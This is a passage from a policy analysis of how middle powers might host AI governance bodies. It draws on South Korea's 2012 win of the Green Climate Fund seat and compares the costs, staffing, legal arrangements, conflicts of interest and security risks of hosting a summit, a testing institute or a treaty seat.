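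Visa delays also matter. The Green Climate Fund's *Logistics note* for a board meeting in South Korea says members' visas take 10 to 12 business days. An AI organisation might have to hold an emergency meeting within 48 hours. Its members would then need to keep permanent delegations in the city, as most countries do in Geneva, or the host would need to issue long-term visas in advance.

### How South Korea won the Green Climate Fund

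Six countries bid in 2012 to host the Green Climate Fund, offering Bonn, Geneva, Mexico City, Warsaw, Windhoek in Namibia, and Songdo in South Korea (Williams 2012, *South Korea to host Green Climate Fund*). The UN climate conference had already created the fund, so the bidders didn't have to persuade other governments to create it.

The Green Climate Fund's criteria for choosing its host country included the legal status and immunities that each country would grant, according to *Selection of the Host Country of the Fund* (2012). Six members of the fund's board assessed the offers. Schalatek, who attended the board's meetings as a civil society observer, reports in *Inching Forward* (2012) that the six members met the bidders, visited sites where necessary and avoided ranking the candidates.

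South Korea's offer included:

- $40 million for a trust fund to help developing countries fight climate change, paid between 2014 and 2017
- $7 million towards the fund's operating costs through 2019
- 15 floors of a new tower

The Korea Times (2012) reported the two sums, and The AsiaN's *Songdo leads fight against climate change* reported that the city of Incheon would provide the floors for free. Before the vote, South Korea had also paid $2.1 million of the $3.5 million that countries had deposited in the fund's account, or about 59%, according to Schalatek's figures.

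South Korea's government also campaigned hard. It hosted the board meeting where the vote took place, and President Lee Myung-bak attended a reception the evening before. Switzerland advertised the 32 international organisations it already hosted. South Korea responded by promising that the fund would be its "only child", implying that having so many others was a disadvantage.

The board's 24 members voted in secret for two and a half hours on 20 October 2012. A bidder needed more than half the votes to win, and after each round without a winner the one with the fewest was eliminated, according to Eco-Business' *Incheon makes final push for fund*. A bidder therefore needs enough committed supporters to survive the early rounds, and then votes from governments whose first choice has been eliminated. The fund never published the counts, but Schalatek heard rumours that Germany was the last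 rival left.

She suggests several reasons for the result. South Korea had no obligation under the climate convention to pay for other countries' climate projects, so richer governments hoped its contribution would set an example for other emerging economies. Some of them also wanted the fund to be far from the convention's secretariat in Bonn. If she is right, Germany's existing role in climate diplomacy partly counted against it. Britain could have the same problem with an AI body if other governments saw it as an extension of the British institute.

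South Korea still had work to do after winning the vote. Gilbert Metcalf, the American board member, insisted that the host give the fund legal personality under domestic law, because uncertainty about the fund's status would put contributions at risk. Egypt's member, Omar El-Arini, objected that the World Bank had once signed a similar agreement with the ozone treaty's fund before that fund had settled its legal position. South Korea signed the headquarters agreement in June 2013, and it took effect in August. According to the Green Climate Fund's *Headquarters*, the offices opened that December, 14 months after the vote.

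### What the seat brought, and what it cost later

The heads of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund attended the opening of the Green Climate Fund in Songdo (IISD, 2013). The Green Climate Fund now employs more than 300 people. De Nevers and MacDonald, in *South Korea wins Green Climate Fund now comes the hard part*, saw the choice of South Korea as a break with the postwar habit of basing international organisations in Europe or the United States. That slightly overstates the change, since the UN Environment Programme had been in Nairobi for decades, but it was an unusual success for an Asian country.

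South Korea has since paid more than six times the $47 million it offered in its 2012 bid. Incheon City's *About the GCF* records a national contribution of $100 million for the fund's first period, from 2015 to 2018, and $200 million for the next. Other rich countries contributed without hosting the fund, so not all of this is a cost of hosting, though a host would be embarrassed to give little to its own organisation.

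Hosting the Green Climate Fund's headquarters has also become less exclusive. The fund's board decided in February 2025 to open regional offices, and 47 countries expressed interest in hosting them, according to the fund's *47 countries express interest in hosting a GCF regional presence*.

### What governments are spending on AI

The table collects the known costs of the roles that governments are now pursuing, with the Green Climate Fund's start-up budget for comparison.

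| Item | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Organising the Geneva AI summit | 2027 | Nearly 6 million Swiss francs |
| British institute, initial funding | From 2023 | More than £100 million |
| American institute | 2024/25 | $10 million |
| Canadian institute | 2024 to 2029 | 50 million Canadian dollars |
| EU AI Office, set-up | 2024 | €46.5 million |
| Singapore's testing centre, set-up | 2022 | 50 million Singapore dollars |
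| Choosing a site for South Korea's Global AI Hub | 2026 | 500 million won |
| Green Climate Fund: board, interim secretariat and trustee | November 2012 to December 2013 | $7.48 million |

The Swiss figure is a federal government estimate reported in ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The institutes' budgets come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG. According to CFG, Britain had promised to keep its institute's annual funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. The sums are not strictly comparable, because the EU office also enforces a law and Singapore's centre does other research.

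The Green Climate Fund's budget of about $6.4 million a year paid for up to 15 full-time staff, consultants, three board meetings and the World Bank's fees as trustee. An organisation with inspectors costs much more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, has around 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. Its members share that budget, so the Netherlands pays only a small part.

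South Korea's spending on its hub is hard to isolate. The 500 million won (roughly $350,000) that 박 reported pays only for choosing a site. For 2027, the science ministry has put the hub in a 1.17 trillion won budget line that also covers AI universities and graduate schools, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The line has no separate figure for the hub.

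South Korea's planned Global AI Hub has so far mainly required diplomatic effort. The country signed letters of intent with six UN bodies in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Korean technology newspaper Electronic Times (전자신문's *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026)). In July, three ministries briefed diplomats from more than 60 countries (이 (2026), in *정부, 주한 외교단에 '글로벌 AI 허브' 합동 브리핑…60여개국 참석*). Incheon, which already hosts the Green Climate Fund, wants to host the hub too and expects the government to choose a site around February 2027 (김 (2026), in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*).

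### Three ambitions over five years

Over five years, a middle power with capable officials but no frontier AI developer could host one summit, run a permanent testing institute, or try to become the seat of a new treaty body. The estimates below are based on annual costs of $150,000 per official and $300,000 per technical specialist, including overheads, and an exchange rate of $1.25 per Swiss franc.

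| Ambition | Item | Five-year cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summit | Organisation | $7.5 million | Sourced: Swiss estimate for 2027 |
| | 20 officials for two years, then 4 for three years | $7.8 million | Assumed |
| | **Total** | **$15 million** | |
| Testing institute | 100 technical staff | $135 million | Number sourced: Britain in 2025; cost assumed |
| | 30 other staff | $20 million | Assumed |
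| | Computing and secure premises, $15 million a year | $68 million | Assumed |
| | **Total** | **$223 million** | |
| Treaty seat | Payments promised in the bid | $47 million | Sourced: South Korea's 2012 offer |
| | Free offices for three years | $15 million | Offer sourced; value assumed |
| | 20 officials for two years, then 10 for three years | $10.5 million | Assumed |
| | **Total** | **$73 million** | |

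The institute runs at half strength in its first year, so its costs are equivalent to four and a half years at full strength. South Korea's promises are in 2012 prices and would be roughly 40% higher in today's prices, which doesn't change the order of the totals.

Money is only part of the requirement, and the three ambitions need very different laws and diplomacy.

| | One summit | Testing institute | Treaty seat |
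|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | None | None to start; later, a right of access to models | A headquarters agreement and a domestic law to give it effect |
| Diplomatic effort | Getting the United States and China to attend and agree on a text | Access agreements with developers, and good relations with their governments | Agreement on a treaty, then a campaign for votes in every member's capital |
| Likely result | A declaration, and perhaps company pledges that the next host may ignore | Repairs to particular models, but no binding norm | Jobs, meetings and prestige, with one vote on the rules |

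On these assumptions, the institute costs about three times as much as the treaty seat and 15 times as much as the summit, but it is the only one of the three likely to change a frontier model within five years. A smaller institute could still be useful. Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars (about $36 million) would pay for only a sixth of this one, so a country with that budget would do better to specialise in one kind of test than to copy Britain.

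The treaty seat has the most uncertain return. No treaty body for frontier AI is seeking a host country, and if six countries bid for one, as in the 2012 contest, five would lose after each spending about $6 million on officials.

All three ambitions together would cost around $311 million over five years. For comparison, South Korea plans to spend 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, on its own AI model in 2027 alone, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). A rich middle power can afford to be a hub, so the other constraints matter more.

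### Elections and salaries

A hub has to outlast the government that starts it. CFG warned in 2024 that elections could change the priorities and resources of AI safety institutes, and that the American institute depended on yearly decisions by Congress. Britain's institute has survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, so a government can protect such a body. It helps if the government promises funding beyond the next election.

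A treaty protects a hosting arrangement better than a budget does. Lee Myung-bak left office four months after South Korea won the right to host the Green Climate Fund, and his successor's foreign minister signed the headquarters agreement. Britain's agreement with the forest institute lasts until both sides agree to end it or the office leaves the country. Summits have no such protection. Velasco and colleagues add that the early summit hosts had expertise in advanced AI that later ones may lack, and a domestic institute would help fill that gap.

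Pay is a harder problem for an institute, because its staff could earn several times as much at an AI company. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is very high pay for the British civil service but not for a frontier AI developer. If technical staff in the imagined institute cost $600,000 each instead of $300,000, its total cost over five years would rise from $223 million to $358 million.

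An international organisation can offer tax-free salaries. A British employee on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, while a foreigner at an exempt organisation would keep nearly all of the same salary. But under terms like the forest institute's, British nationals and permanent residents would still pay tax, so the exemption would attract foreign staff but wouldn't help Britain keep its own.

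Interesting work can make up for some of the difference in pay. Some AI companies told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. Good staff therefore bring access to models, and access helps recruit more good staff. A new institute has neither, so it should expect to pay the most in its first years.

### Courting the industry

Governments that want to host AI rules usually want AI investment as well. In September 2026 Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the Geneva summit, said its most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). That aim could conflict with the summit's other theme, trust. If a company were deciding whether to build a research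 centre in Zurich, Swiss officials would have a reason to keep a proposal the company disliked off the agenda, and they could do so without anyone outside the government knowing.

The Swiss government bars the summit's sponsors from influencing its strategy, official agenda or political results. This is a good rule, but it doesn't cover a company that offers jobs in Switzerland and doesn't sponsor the summit.

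South Korea has a more direct conflict of interest, because its science ministry is responsible for both the Global AI Hub and the programme to build a Korean frontier model. If the hub ever compared the safety of AI systems, the ministry would be hosting the evaluators while funding one of the systems being compared. This is unlikely for now, because the hub works on climate, health and food.

The Green Climate Fund's rules for choosing its host offer a partial remedy. They barred anyone who represented a candidate country from the committee that assessed the offers, and required the committee's members to disclose any conflict of interest. A host of AI talks could similarly appoint a chair from outside the ministry that promotes investment, and disclose its officials' meetings with developers. These steps would cost little, but they can't remove the conflict entirely. A country with no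 AI industry would look more impartial but have fewer people who understand the models.

### Secret models and diplomatic immunity

A tester may hold an unreleased model, a list of its weaknesses and instructions for getting around its safeguards, any of which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. It is usually safest to keep the model on the developer's computers and have testers connect remotely, but the developer can then watch what they try. Moving the model to the institute's computers gives the testers privacy but makes the institute responsible for preventing theft.

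A headquarters agreement protects an organisation from its host, but it can also limit what the host can do against a spy inside. The forest institute's terms normally keep the host's security service out of the building, the archives and official communications, though Article 13 would let Britain act anyway to safeguard national security. If an AI organisation's members won a narrower exception, the host might need permission even to investigate a suspected theft, and it could not search the bags of delegates from rival states.

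A country that wanted both a treaty body and a national testing institute should keep them in separate buildings under separate laws. The institute could vet its staff and accept inspections by the security service, then share only its findings with the treaty body. Governments that distrusted the host would have to accept some of those findings on trust, unless their own institutes could repeat the tests.

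### Rules the host did not choose

A host also has to accept decisions it opposed. South Korea could not keep the Green Climate Fund's offices in Songdo alone once the board wanted a presence elsewhere. A host also has to let in the institution's critics. Citing recent incidents, Schalatek warned in 2012 that the South Korean government must let in "critical international civil society voices".

An AI safety body could make greater demands. Its members might require every state to open its frontier models to foreign testers, or to delay a release after a failed test. A host with no frontier developer would give up little by agreeing. But if South Korea hosted the body and the country's own model programme succeeded, it would have to let the body delay the release of a model that had cost Korean taxpayers trillions of won.
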